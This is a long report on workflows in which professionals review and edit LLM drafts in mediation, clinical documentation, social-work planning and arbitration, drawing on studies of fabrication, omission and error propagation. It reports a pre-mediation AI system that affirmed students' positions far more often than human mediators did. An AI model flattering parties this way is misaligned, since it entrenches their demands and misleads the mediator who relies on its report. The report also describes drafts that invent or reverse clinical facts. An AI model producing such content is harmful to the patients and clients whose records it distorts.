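# Mediator-in-the-loop design: professional review of AI drafts in mediation, health care, law and social services

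## What is a review-and-refine workflow?

In a review-and-refine workflow, a large language model (LLM) writes a draft, and a trained professional checks it, edits it, and approves or rejects it before anyone acts on it. An LLM, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is trained on text and produces new text in response to instructions and context. Doctors use this workflow for clinical notes, lawyers for legal documents, social workers for case records, and mediators for messages to people in dispute.

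In mediation, a review-and-refine workflow lets the mediator edit an AI draft before sending it. In one example, John has sold Jane a camera that arrived broken, and he blames the postal service. A mediator following their chat presses a button and gets a suggested message that asks both of them for the camera's model, value and condition at the time of the sale. It also includes a remark that the packaging is partly responsible, which comes close to telling John he is at fault. The mediator rewrites that sentence, keeps the questions and sends the message. The dispute and the mediator are fictitious, but OpenAI's GPT-4 generated the draft on an experimental platform. *LLMediator* (Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef, 2023), which presents the platform and the draft, notes that the packaging remark could pass for an opinion, which a mediator may not want to give.

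In a review-and-refine workflow, a model writes the first draft, a person trained to do the job can change or discard it, and the text affects nobody until that person signs off on it. Sign-off is the recorded act of adopting the text, such as signing a medical note or clicking "send". By signing off, the reviewer takes responsibility for every word, including those the model wrote.

Health authorities have based much of their guidance on that last feature. Atiku (2026), in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, analysed 74 official documents relevant to ambient scribes, programs that record a consultation and draft a note from it. He found a recurring assumption that the machine's text stays provisional until a clinician reviews and authenticates it. Ontario's privacy regulator even requires software that flags unreviewed content and blocks its disclosure. Atiku calls the assumption a "drafting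 fiction" because the documents only partly specify the work that turns a draft into a reliable record.

### Mediation, and the term "mediator-in-the-loop"

The Singapore Convention on Mediation, an international treaty, defines mediation as a process in which parties try to settle their dispute amicably with the help of a third person "lacking the authority to impose a solution upon the parties to the dispute". A judge can impose a decision, and so can an arbitrator, a private decision-maker whom the parties agree to obey. Morris-Sharma explains in a United Nations lecture on the convention that the parties in mediation reach the outcome themselves instead of having it imposed from outside.

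One sentence about packaging matters so much because mediators have no authority to enforce anything. Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 professional mediators for *MedAIting with the Mediators* and found that they rely instead on persuasion, trust and careful communication. A mediator who seems to favour one side has little influence left.

In this report, "mediator-in-the-loop" means a review-and-refine workflow in which the reviewer is a mediator or, by extension, another professional who stands between the model and the people its text affects. The term is not established, but writers on automation commonly use "human in the loop" for a person who takes part in an otherwise automated process. Extending the term to other professions has a limit, because a mediator owes the same neutrality to both parties, whereas a doctor works for one patient. A draft can therefore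 be accurate in every fact and still be wrong for mediation because it favors one party.

### How the draft comes about, and how it goes wrong

*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes how an ambient scribe drafts text, and the core of this description also applies to other drafting tools. The software splits the source text (here a transcript) into small units and converts them into numbers. It uses these to calculate which continuations are likely, given the transcript, the formatting instructions and the patterns it learned from large bodies of text. It adds a piece, recalculates, and repeats until it reaches a stopping condition. This procedure favours plausible, coherent prose, but the basic loop doesn't include checking finished sentences against what the patient said.

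One result is fabrication, often called hallucination, which is content in the draft that has no basis in the source material. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* reports several cases in which a doctor on the phone said that a drug was under consideration or ready to give, and the summary recorded it as given. In a subtler case that the raters also marked down, the model inferred a brain complication of liver disease from a patient's confusion and history of cirrhosis, though nobody on the call had mentioned that complication. A good doctor might have drawn the same inference, but it still counted as a hallucination because the source must support a statement, even if the statement is true.

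An omission is the opposite fault, where something that mattered in the source is missing from the draft. Every useful summary leaves things out, and *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider health care, notes that deciding what can safely go requires judgment. Omissions are also common. Kuhn cites a simulated test of five ambient scribes in which omissions accounted for about three-quarters of all errors. They are hard to catch because a missing symptom leaves no odd sentence on the page, so the reviewer has to remember it or return to the recording.

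*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences. The study found a fabrication rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%, and the annotators judged 44% of the fabrications serious enough to affect diagnosis or management. If 1.47% of sentences contained a fabrication and errors were independent, a 30-sentence note would have about a 36% chance of containing at least one. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, gives 1.47% as the bottom of a published range that runs up to 61.6%.

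### Three other ways to divide the work

*Robots in the Middle* (2024) lists three options for writing a mediator's messages: a human writes them, a human writes them with help from a model, or the model writes them alone. The last option already exists as a commercial product. Mediation Magazine's *Meet Adri* profiles an AI mediator from the company Dyspute.ai that questions each party in a private chat and then makes the first settlement proposal. The founder, Renee Jackson, told the magazine that the original test version had no human in it and that many testers would have felt more comfortable with one. In the rebuilt version, a human mediator can see everything, including the private chats, and can step in when a case stalls.

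That arrangement has a human in the loop, but it is supervision rather than review-and-refine. Adri's proposals reach the parties without waiting for a mediator's approval, whereas a review-and-refine workflow sends nothing until a person approves it. The difference matters most when the reviewer is busy, and Jackson says her customers may be managing hundreds of cases.

A professional can also write the draft and have a model check it. A lawyer, for example, might ask a model to look for gaps or an aggressive tone in a letter. Westermann and colleagues built a similar program for the parties themselves. It detects inflammatory wording in a message and offers a calmer version, and the writer can send either one. When the person writes first, they form a view before seeing any machine text, but they still have to do the drafting, which most people hoped to hand over.

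Alternatively, the software can only find information and leave all the writing to the professional. ALPAC (1966), the report of a committee that advised US government agencies on machine translation, describes an early example. At a German military translation agency, a computer printed a document's technical terms in the order they occurred, with their German equivalents, and a human translated the text. Such a glossary can contain a wrong term, and a legal search tool can return the wrong case. But the professional has to compose each sentence, so a human has thought through every paragraph before anyone signs off on it.

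### Older forms of the same arrangement

Professionals put their names to other people's drafts long before language models existed. Judges issue opinions that their law clerks first wrote. Doctors dictated notes to a typist, and later to speech-recognition software, and corrected the result. As Kuhn points out, a doctor who dictates composes the note, and the software only transcribes it. An ambient scribe composes the note itself from a conversation, so the doctor has to check whether it is a fair account of the whole visit, which is a much broader check than whether it matches what they dictated. A clerk also composes, but a judge can ask a clerk why a paragraph is there and learn over the years which clerks to trust with what.

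The closest precedent for the review-and-refine workflow is in machine translation, where correcting the machine's output is called "post-editing". When the Georgetown University project tried to produce usable translations in 1962, after eight years of work, it had to resort to post-editing. According to ALPAC, the result "took slightly longer to do" than ordinary human translation and cost more. The committee also reported a test on Russian physics texts, in which readers of raw machine output scored 29% lower on comprehension than readers of a human translation. Post-editing narrowed the gap to 13%.

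The translators disagreed about how hard post-editing was. In *ALPAC*, Hutchins (1996) re-examined an appendix of the committee's report and found that eight translators had judged post-editing harder than translating, six about as hard, and eight easier. Most thought it tedious, but many found the machine's technical terms useful. Hutchins criticizes the committee for emphasizing the negative responses when the overall result was inconclusive.

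These figures are not a reliable guide to present-day drafts. The output of the 1960s was broken English that obviously needed work. Language models write smoothly, so reviewers spend less time repairing sentences but also lose the warning that clumsy sentences gave. Kuhn worries that a note that reads as if a clinician wrote it may discourage the scrutiny it needs.

### What supporters promise and what critics doubt

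The first promised gain is speed. One mediator told Garcia Ayala and colleagues that drafting a settlement agreement can take up to seven hours. Eight of the 21 mediators wanted help with agreements, and four, when asked about agendas, wanted a model to write a first draft that they would then "review and refine". Supporters also expect more consistent documents, and there is some evidence for this in medicine. *For the record* reports that AI-generated notes scored well for organisation and thoroughness, although Kuhn cites a usability study in which unedited drafts were longer than manual summaries and scored worse.

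Another hope is that professionals will give clients more attention. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that eye contact improved once the keyboard was out of the way, and that documentation time per outpatient visit fell by about 30% in a first evaluation, though this is one clinic's account of its own trial. Finally, because a named professional still signs, the client knows whom to hold accountable, and the institution does not have to treat a machine as an author.

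The first doubt is whether reviewers will catch the errors. The same cardiologists saw the stomach drug *pantoprazole* rendered as the Dutch word for "plant care", and once found advice to continue chemotherapy in a draft for a heart clinic. Mistakes this odd are probably easy to catch. A plausible but wrong dose is more dangerous, especially if automation bias, the tendency to check a machine's output less than it needs, sets in after many good drafts. A draft may also influence the reviewer's own thinking. Westermann and colleagues raise the possibility of anchoring, the pull of a first answer on later judgment. For example, a mediator who reads a suggested compromise may never consider asking a question instead.

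Checking may also take as long as writing. The time saved is the time needed to write from scratch, minus the time needed to read the draft, compare it with the source and correct it. The comparison takes the longest, and a hurried reviewer can skip it without the finished text showing it. This makes it harder to achieve both speed and safety than either alone, and researchers who measure only the minutes saved cannot distinguish efficient checking from no checking. Westermann and colleagues acknowledge that the time saving in their own system is an assumption that needs testing. Garcia Ayala and colleagues expect AI agents in mediation to create new work for mediators, who would have to oversee them, defend them and sometimes push back.

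### Why the check matters so much to the person affected

The person a text is about usually sees the final version at most. Jane and John would read the mediator's message without knowing which sentences came from a model or what the mediator removed. A patient may never open the note of a visit, but the next doctor may act on it, when the patient is no longer there to say "I stopped taking that in March." Kuhn adds that errors can spread into billing and legal liability. In most cases the reviewer is the last person who knows what happened and can still change the text.

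A leaflet from the Royal Devon health service in England, which Atiku quotes, nevertheless assures patients that clinicians will "always review the notes". Patients cannot tell whether that review was careful or cursory. Atiku found that the official documents broadly agree that clinicians must check, but agree far less on how they should do it or how long it should take.

Some designs let the affected people see the draft. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) describes a system for construction disputes at the American Arbitration Association. A model summarises the case, and the parties check the summary for accuracy before the model begins its legal analysis. A human arbitrator reads the summary and the parties' comments, and later reviews the award that the model drafts and revises it if necessary.

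## How is such a workflow built, from intake to sign-off?

The work between a client's first words and a signed document has eight stages: capture of the source material, structuring, prompting, drafting, presentation to the reviewer, editing, sign-off, and storage of the edit log. The edit log contains the draft, the final text and the differences between them. In a small tool, such as the one that suggests messages to a mediator, several stages merge. For a longer document, such as a hospital discharge plan, somebody has to make a decision at every stage, and each can introduce a different kind of error.

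### The eight stages

At capture, the designers decide what material the model will receive, such as a recording, a referral letter or a set of records. An ambient scribe receives only sound, so it misses body language and visible distress, as *Beyond human ears* points out. Speech recognition also makes mistakes. In an example from *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026), a clinician says "hypertension", the transcript reads "hypotension", and the language model writes a fluent paragraph about the wrong condition. The software can also attribute words to the wrong person. Kuhn warns that a clinician's question may appear in the note as the patient's statement. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians reported drafts that recorded a spouse's transplant status as the patient's, or included a chemotherapy discussion about someone else because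 a nurse had walked into the room.

*Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) concludes that the quality of the transcript effectively determines the quality of the note, because the model that writes the note works mainly from the transcript. One remedy is to ask the clinician, who was present, about gaps in the draft. The system in *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) does this with a limited number of questions, each no longer than 20 words.

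Structuring sorts the material into a standard form. Yuan, Rui and colleagues (2025), in *LCDS*, present a Chinese system that drafts hospital discharge summaries. It converts every uploaded record into one format, then consults a table that lists which documents usually supply each part of a summary. The developers compiled this table from 500 earlier cases. If the preferred document lacks the information, the software tries the next one listed. This keeps irrelevant text away from the model, but a fact recorded in an unusual place may be lost before drafting begins.

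The prompt contains the instructions for the draft. For LCDS, medical experts helped to write rules for each part of the summary, and a doctor can adjust them, for example to include eye-pressure results. A gap in these rules is worse than an error in one draft because it produces the same omission for every patient. Prompts also make the right output more likely but do not guarantee it. *TSAssistant* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for drug-safety reports at the pharmaceutical company Roche, calls them "soft constraints" for this reason.

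At the drafting stage, the model can fabricate, omit or reverse what happened. In the talk *AI and the Clinical Note*, Yazdany, a rheumatologist, describes a patient who had serious side effects from the drug tacrolimus. The decision was to stop the drug, but the AI scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." In long documents, later sections can also have weaker support. Zheng and colleagues found that when a single model wrote a whole drug-safety report, the share of factual sentences with traceable support fell to about 90% in some later sections, as judged by a second model. The drop was smaller when a separate model wrote each section with only a summary of the earlier findings.

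Designers then decide what the reviewer sees next to the draft. In LCDS, clicking a sentence in the draft highlights the sentences in the patient's record that support it. A language model also generates these links, so they can be wrong, and they do not show what the draft leaves out.

During editing, the reviewer can retype a passage or ask the model to revise it. Asking the model saves typing, but the model can damage text that was correct. Zheng and colleagues made twelve revision requests and had an expert label all 470 sentences that changed. The expert judged 72.6% of the changes beneficial, 5.3% harmful and the rest neutral. When the request was to make sections consistent with each other, 14.3% of the changes were harmful. After such a request, the reviewer has to read every changed sentence, including those the reviewer did not intend to change.

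At sign-off, an organisation decides who may adopt the text and whether they adopt it whole or piece by piece. The typical error is to sign a draft without reading it, which is tempting when the draft is good. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians changed only an estimated 8.3% of the content across 24 cases, but their review took as long as before because they couldn't know in advance which parts needed changing and still had to verify everything.

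Finally, the software stores the edit log. LCDS keeps both the machine's summary and the expert's corrected version, and its developers use the pairs to train the model further. If the expert missed an error, the model will learn it as a correct answer. An organisation that keeps only the final text avoids that problem, but it can't find out later what, if anything, its reviewers changed.

### MedSWFlow, a complete example

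*MedSWFlow* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2026) documents an open-source system for medical social workers, the hospital staff who help patients and families with matters such as discharge, money and care at home. The program runs on the user's computer and sends text through the user's account to an outside language model, such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek. The program controls the instructions and the order of the work, and the outside model writes the text.

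The program has five layers. The input layer sorts the referral into five modules: medical background, family and social context, psychosocial problems, resources and constraints, and the referral request itself. The profiling layer turns the sorted material into a case profile. The planning layer sets the order of six planning stages, and the prompt layer turns each stage into instructions and sends them to the model. The output layer assembles the results into an assessment form and a service plan, which the user can export to Word.

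The case profile reorganizes the facts by their use in planning. Mao and colleagues give the example of a relative who refuses to accept a discharge. The input layer records this once, under family context. In the profile, it can appear as a limit on caregiving capacity, a family conflict, a source of pressure on the hospital and an ethical concern, so several later stages can use it. The profile also lists missing information and assumptions that need checking. Because the profile stays in intermediate storage and does not appear in the final plan, the reviewer may miss a gap recorded there unless a later stage repeats it.

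Each of the six planning stages has defined inputs and a limit on what the model may do:

| Stage | Works from | Produces | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case assessment | Sorted referral and case profile | An account of the client's functioning, participation and surroundings | No interventions, no inferred facts |
| Problem analysis | Assessment | One or two priority problems and what stands in the way | Keep documented facts apart from assumptions |
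| Goal setting | Problem analysis | Short-, medium- and longer-term goals | No goals that nobody could verify |
| Intervention planning | Assessment, problem analysis and goals | Actions, with who does what, for whom and when | No vague recommendations |
| Risk anticipation | The four earlier stages | Risks, their triggers and the actions they affect | No assumption that the plan is feasible |
| Planned effect evaluation | Goals, interventions and risks | Measures of progress and of delivery | Measures must match the goals and actions |

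The goals, for example, are based on the problem analysis, which is based on the assessment. A mistake in the assessment can therefore affect every later stage, even if the model then follows its instructions perfectly.

The main safeguard is a rule against inventing information that the referral lacks. The program checks whether the referral contains enough information for a plan, and distinguishes between essential information, vague statements that need clarifying, and details that would be helpful but aren't essential. Where information is missing, the instructions require the model to write "unknown" or "requires further assessment" and forbid it to invent family support, client preferences or community services. But this rule is part of a prompt, and Mao and colleagues acknowledge that a connected model may still produce unsupported content.

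### An invented discharge case

Suppose Mr Weber, 81, has had hip surgery and lives alone on the third floor of a building without a lift. The ward nurse adds in the referral: "Daughter visits daily. Discharge planned for Friday. Please arrange support at home." Mr Weber is fictitious, and the text below is an illustration of the workflow, not output from the software.

The input layer files the operation under medical background and the daughter under family context. The nurse has not recorded whether the daughter can look after her father, so the profile should list caregiving capacity as unknown. Suppose the model breaks the rule at the assessment stage and writes that the daughter is the main carer. The problem analysis then focuses on the stairs, because care seems settled. The goal becomes a return home on Friday with family support, and the service plan includes the line "The daughter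 will help Mr Weber wash and dress each morning for the first two weeks."

The social worker objects that visiting a ward does not mean agreeing to provide personal care, and that nobody has asked Mr Weber whether he wants his daughter to wash him. She changes the line to: "Whether the daughter can help at home is unknown. The social worker will ask her and Mr Weber separately by Wednesday, and will check whether a home-care service could start on Saturday."

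The correction fixes one line, but the draft may also list "daughter becomes overtired" as a risk and the number of mornings she helped as a measure of success. The social worker has to find and fix those lines too, or the signed plan will contradict itself.

Mao and colleagues describe a scenario in which a 92-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease had her discharge delayed by more than four weeks. The draft sensibly proposed that the woman, her daughter, the social worker and a possible care home meet to agree on who would do what. That referral already stated that the daughter was unwilling to take full responsibility for care. Mr Weber's case is harder because the decisive fact is missing.

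### What experts made of the plans

The same research group has evaluated plans from this six-stage workflow with expert medical social workers. Mao and colleagues cite that study, by Song and colleagues, as a submitted manuscript, and it does not appear to be public as of October 2026. They report none of its scores, saying only that its findings support treating the plans as drafts for human review and do not establish that the workflow is effective in practice.

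A small study of a different system, *Can AI write my care plans?* (Oras, Puis and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of what such reviewers find. Care managers chose 11 of their own patients and judged care plans that ChatGPT-5 had written from the patients' records. They called nine of the 11 plans safe or minimally risky. In three plans they found outdated or misplaced diagnoses, including one that belonged to a patient's spouse, and in two cases they thought medication errors could pose a clinical risk if uncorrected. Only four reviewers thought the plans added meaningfully to what they already knew. The study is too small to show how often such faults occur, and it did not measure how many errors the care managers overlooked.

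The MedSWFlow paper uses three scenarios to illustrate how the program behaves, but it doesn't test quality of care or staff workload. Mao and colleagues don't report how often models followed the rule about unknown information, and they don't compare the six stages with a single prompt. Their claim that staged drafts are easier to inspect is untested but plausible, since a social worker can see which statements are facts and which are plans.

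### Choices that distinguish one workflow from another

The reviewer's task can differ greatly between two systems that use the same model, depending partly on who starts the draft. On the platform that Westermann and colleagues built, the mediator requests a suggestion and can read the dispute first. An ambient scribe produces a draft without a separate request, so the text may be ready before the clinician has thought about how to describe the case.

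Designers also choose how much text the reviewer judges at once. MedSWFlow gives the reviewer two whole documents, while the interface in *EndoExtract* (2026), which extracts data from ultrasound reports on endometriosis, has the reviewer confirm or edit one field at a time. Small units make it harder to skip a passage, but they can make it easier to miss a contradiction between two fields that each look fine alone.

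Workflows differ in whether they show the source beside the draft. EndoExtract shows both in a split view and highlights the evidence for each field. Its developers tried the interface in a workshop with four experts. Such a workshop can show whether people find the evidence, but not whether they miss fewer errors.

Finally, workflows differ in how easily the reviewer can reject what the system produces. *EviStreams* (2026), a system that collects data from medical studies, lets the reviewer approve, edit or reject its plan for each item before any code runs. LCDS has buttons for editing, commenting and exporting, but Yuan and colleagues mention none for discarding a summary. If accepting takes one click and rejecting means writing the document from scratch, a tired reviewer has a strong reason to accept. Software can also stop by default. *Paper Pilot* (2026), a workflow for scientific manuscripts,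 does not start drafting until the topic, target journal and section are defined.

### One final review or several along the way

Mr Weber's plan shows why the timing of review matters. After the assessment, the social worker could have caught the mistake by comparing one sentence about his daughter with one sentence in the referral. By the end, the mistake had spread into the plan's goals, actions, risks and measures of success.

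*meta-pipe* (2026) describes a ten-stage system for reviewing medical research. It calculates that if each stage is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, only about 60% of runs will be right from start to finish. For six stages, the figure would be about 74%. According to the paper, this calculation substantially overstates the problem because people correct some errors along the way and many mistakes don't affect later stages.

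Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, directly measured how errors spread. They built a chain of four models that wrote financial reports. Each model received only the previous model's text. In their example, the first model gives a company's costs as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The second calculates an 8.3% rise from the wrong number, and the third writes a paragraph attributing the rise to supply problems. The last model, which has no source documents, approves the paragraph as well reasoned.

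The researchers planted 346 errors of this kind after the first stage. GPT-4o, working without the correct figures, spotted 72.0% of them at that point but only 50.9% in the final text. A program that had the correct figures spotted 91.9% at the earlier point and 67.1% in the final text. Access to the source helps a great deal, but it doesn't fully make up for checking late, because by then a wrong number may appear only as a percentage or a confident phrase.

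They also compared where to put the checks. With an automatic check after each of the first three stages, 16.2% of the errors survived into the final report, against 58.4% with a single check at the end and 60.7% with none. The first check accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The comparison is unfair to final review, though, because the check at the end could only flag errors, whereas a human reviewer can also correct them. The errors were also wrong numbers, which are easier to define and match than a wrong impression of a family. The experiment is good evidence that errors become harder to see, but we can infer little from it about how much a social worker would gain from staged review.

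Dividing the work into stages does not help by itself. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) found that chains of models without clear roles and checks did worse than one competent model alone. On the hardest test, GPT-4o introduced an error in 40.49% of cases when it planned the work for the other models. MedSWFlow is exposed to this problem because its prototype divides the drafting into stages but does not yet give the reviewer a screen for each one. Mao and colleagues call for human review throughout, but list these screens as future work.

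Staged review also has drawbacks. The reviewer has to stop several times, often to approve something that was fine, and may start approving by habit. Corrections also have to carry forward, and in about a third of the cases where Singh and Pawar's checks caught an error, the next model removed the wrong figure but failed to insert the right one. The benefit of staging is still uncertain for human review. *meta-pipe* describes its five human checkpoints as a way to build trust rather than a proven improvement in quality.

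An extra check makes most sense where later text starts to depend on a fact that the reviewer can still compare with its source. For example, experts using the Roche tool review each section so that a wrong finding about a gene does not reach the sections that combine the evidence. In the arbitration system, the parties check the summary before the legal analysis begins. In MedSWFlow, the check would come after the case assessment. A mediator's three-sentence message has no such point, so one careful reading before sending is enough. A long plan needs a final reading as well as the earlier check, because its goals and actions can contradict each other only once both are written.

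## How do mediators work with drafts?

In an online dispute, a mediator's draft may be only three sentences long, and the chat it is based on is on the same screen, so the mediator can check the facts in seconds. Judging how the message will affect two people who are angry with each other is much harder. Westermann and colleagues built LLMediator, the platform behind the camera dispute, for this setting.

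### LLMediator, a draft on request

When the mediator asks for a draft, the program sends GPT-4 the ten latest messages and a short prompt to act as a mediator, guide the parties towards a settlement and not take sides. The mediator can add their own instruction, and then sends the draft unchanged or edits it first.

The extra instruction affects how much is left to the model. Without one, the model determines the approach as well as the wording. When John asked why he should be liable for the broken camera, the model proposed a claim against the postal service, which nobody had requested. When the mediator told it to ask about insurance, it generated a question about which trading platform John had used. The instruction for the draft with the packaging remark was to ask only about the camera's model, value and condition. The model added the remark even though the prompt had told it to remain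 neutral.

The ten-message limit can cause errors in longer disputes. If Jane wrote in her second message that she had thrown the box away, a draft written thirty messages into the chat may ask her to photograph the box. A mediator who has read the whole chat will notice the mistake. However, Westermann and colleagues worry that mediators may start to rely on the draft to understand what the parties wrote. A mediator who does that would not know the chat well enough to catch the mistake.

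LLMediator has two other functions, and no mediator reviews the text in either. One rewords a party's angry message more calmly, and the party reviews the result and chooses between the two versions. That choice matters because the rewording can lose important elements of the message, as it did in two published examples, although Westermann and colleagues thought that it kept them. A message that ended "You are the worst friend ever, we are done!" came back with the words "As friends, let's discuss this issue". In a quarrel over an overhanging tree, the writer said he had told his neighbour about it on 3 April. The calmer version says that he noticed it on 3 April, which leaves open whether the neighbour knew.

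The remaining function lets the model act as the mediator. When a party asks for help, the model's message goes straight into the chat. The model writes these messages by the same procedure as the drafts, so a remark like the one about packaging would reach John and Jane before anyone could remove it. Westermann and colleagues see a use for this in disputes too small to justify paying a human mediator, but they want considerable research before anyone deploys it.

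They evaluated the program only qualitatively, by running it on a few fictitious disputes and discussing the results. They did not measure how long a mediator needs to check a draft or how often a mediator would miss a problem. They suggested a later test with experienced mediators and with students playing the parties.

### Comparing the written messages

All three developers of LLMediator later joined a larger team for *Robots in the Middle*, a study of whether a model's messages are as good as a person's. The team wrote 50 short disputes of four messages each, about matters such as lost parcels, noisy dogs and refused repairs. For each dispute, a team member and GPT-4o separately chose one to three ways to intervene from a list of 13 in a Canadian government guide. The list includes calming emotions, narrowing the issues and suggesting a break. Each then wrote a message, and other people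 compared the results without knowing who had written what.

The evaluators rated the model's choice of approach as good as or better than the human's in 62% of cases, but they preferred it only slightly more often, in 22 disputes compared with 19 for the human's. The model did better at writing messages, which evaluators rated equal to or better than the human's in 84% of cases and preferred outright in 60%. The model always wrote these messages using the approach the human had chosen, so the 84% figure doesn't measure the quality of its messages when it also picks the approach.

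One dispute concerned an embarrassing photo on social media. The human writer said the other party "must delete the picture" because keeping it was illegal. The model suggested posting a different picture that both parties found funny. The evaluator preferred the model's message, and a mediator would probably agree that telling one party what the law is was a mistake. The human writers often made this kind of mistake by proposing very specific solutions or saying who was at fault. They also misunderstood the disputes more often than the model did.

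But none of the writers or evaluators had experience in mediation, and none was a native English speaker, which may have favoured the model's smooth prose. The disputes also ended after the mediator's message, so nobody knows whether either version would have helped. A newer model would not remove these limits. The study compares two finished messages, one by a layperson and one by the model, and no mediator edited either.

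### Experiments with live disputes

In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues used a role-play in which a buyer believes a seller sent the wrong basketball jersey, the seller refuses a refund, and each has posted a bad review of the other. They first had GPT-4 read 1,782 recorded disputes and, after each exchange, rate from one to ten how badly the parties needed a mediator. The ratings averaged 5.5 for disputes that ended without agreement and 3.2 for those that ended with one. In a separate comparison on 20 disputes, 71 people preferred the model's intervention and 35 preferred a novice's.

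Hale and colleagues then placed human novices as mediators in 98 live disputes. Parties settled 81% of the time when the novice spoke up and 77% when the novice stayed silent, a gap that could easily be chance. The novices rated their own performance higher than the parties did. In the half of disputes where the novice's timing was most like what a model would have done, 11% failed, compared with 29% in the other half. Hale and colleagues read this as a sign of the model's potential. Another explanation is that both the novice and the model tend to stay silent in calm disputes, which the parties will probably settle anyway. The model never spoke to the parties, and the novices never saw its suggestions.

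The model did join the conversation in a later experiment. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, recruited 164 people to play the seller against a buyer played by GPT-4o. An AI mediated 55 of the disputes and a novice human mediated 50, while 59 had no mediator. After each message in the AI group, a small model rated the need for intervention out of ten. If the rating was above seven, GPT-5, a larger model, wrote a message that went to the parties without human review.

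The AI calmed the sellers somewhat. On a scale from zero to one, their negative emotion fell from 0.24 before its messages to 0.18 after them, while human mediators produced no significant change. However, another language model scored the emotions. Its scores agreed moderately with human ratings for anger and hardly at all for fear, and the effect on anger alone narrowly missed statistical significance. The calmer tone also didn't clearly lead to more settlements. Someone walked away in 47.3% of disputes with the AI, 58.0% with a human mediator and 54.2% with none, but groups this small could easily differ that much by chance.

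The AI and the novices differed more in what they wrote. The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the novices. A typical AI message offered two complete packages, such as a return for a full refund or a partial refund with the buyer keeping the jersey, while a typical novice told the parties that both sides would have to compromise. When the parties cared about different things and could both gain from a trade, the disputes the AI mediated tended to produce better deals, although the evidence for this is weak. Hale and Gratch place the AI's style close to evaluative mediation, in which the mediator proposes solutions. A facilitative mediator, who helps the parties talk and leaves the solutions to them, would have to delete the main point of many of the AI's messages.

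*SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests mediation without human participants. Language models play the parties in 40 scenarios modelled on real conflicts, in fields from health care to international relations. The benchmark includes only scenarios that the simulated parties failed to settle in three attempts without a mediator. Eight models then mediated each scenario under 15 conditions, with changes to the parties' temper, culture, number, history or bargaining style, for a total of 4,800 runs.

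The main score is the share of the remaining disagreement that the mediator closes:

consensus gain = (agreement with mediator − agreement without) ÷ (1 − agreement without) × 100

If the parties reach 0.4 on a scale from zero to one by themselves and 0.6 with a mediator, the mediator has closed a third of the gap between 0.4 and one. The best model, GPT-5.4-mini, averaged 34.4, and the weakest averaged 15.7. Scores averaged 41.3 for disputes over purchases and similar deals but 16.6 for conflicts inside an organisation, so tests that use only a quarrel between buyer and seller may make models look better than they are. Yun and colleagues tested small commercial models and openly available ones, and the largest models might score higher. Here too, no professional sees the model's messages before the simulated parties do.

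### A report for the mediator

The system that comes closest to a review-and-refine workflow prepares people before the parties meet. Mediators often skip this stage. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 mediators, which found that 34% held no substantive talks before the first session in civil cases, and 61% held none in family cases.

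Bergen and Kraus divided the preparation among four copies of GPT-4o with different instructions. One talks privately with the party about what they want and what they could give up. Another estimates the party's priorities and mood from their answers. A third checks each message before the party sees it and can send it back for rewriting. The last turns the conversation into a report for the human mediator that lists the party's interests and emotional themes and suggests topics for the session.

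In the first of two studies, 38 students prepared for a dispute between roommates about chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty talked to the system and 18 to a professional mediator, each for eight to ten minutes. Trust in the mediator and confidence in a good outcome rose by similar amounts in both groups. The system estimated the students' preferences more accurately than the professionals did, with an average error of 0.61 compared with 0.95.

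But the system agreed with people too much. It affirmed what the student said in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% for the human mediators. Students who had talked to the system then attached slightly more importance to their demands, while those who had talked to a person attached less. A mediator may therefore face two parties whom the software has separately encouraged. For the second study, with 22 students, Bergen and Kraus told the system to challenge vague answers and made the checking stricter. Affirmation fell to 16.8% of messages. Trust rose by less than in the first study, and the increase was no longer statistically significant.

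The studies tested the private conversation, in which the model acts alone. The report would be a draft for a mediator to review, but no mediator assessed it, and no joint session followed. Bergen and Kraus warn that a report may misrepresent what a party wants. The mediator would have trouble noticing this because they were not in the conversation. To check, they would have to read the transcript or ask the party again, which would use up some of the time the system saved.

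Published experiments show a fair amount about what models write to people in dispute but almost nothing about what mediators do with a draft. A search of research preprints found no field trial in which mediators edited model drafts in real disputes. Mediation services or companies may have run such trials without publishing them as preprints.

### What 21 mediators asked for

The best evidence on working mediators comes from Garcia Ayala and colleagues' interviews with 21 mediators, 16 in the United States and five in the United Arab Emirates. The mediators had an average of 13.6 years of experience and handled workplace, family, business and small-claims disputes. They mostly described what they wanted rather than what they already used.

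| Stage | Help they wanted | Number who asked |
|---|---|---|
| Before the session | A first draft of the agenda | 4 |
| While parties air their grievances | Live notes and suggested questions | 10 |
| During negotiation | Charts of the issues and each side's position | 6 |
| During negotiation and as agreement nears | An AI co-mediator that supports without taking over | 16 |
| After the session | A draft of the agreement | 8 |

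Summaries appear at several stages and are not counted separately. Emma, for example, wanted to give ChatGPT her raw notes from the interviews before a community mediation. Ivy wanted summaries during the session and a "tone-meter" that would turn an insult about picking up the children into a brief, friendly sentence.

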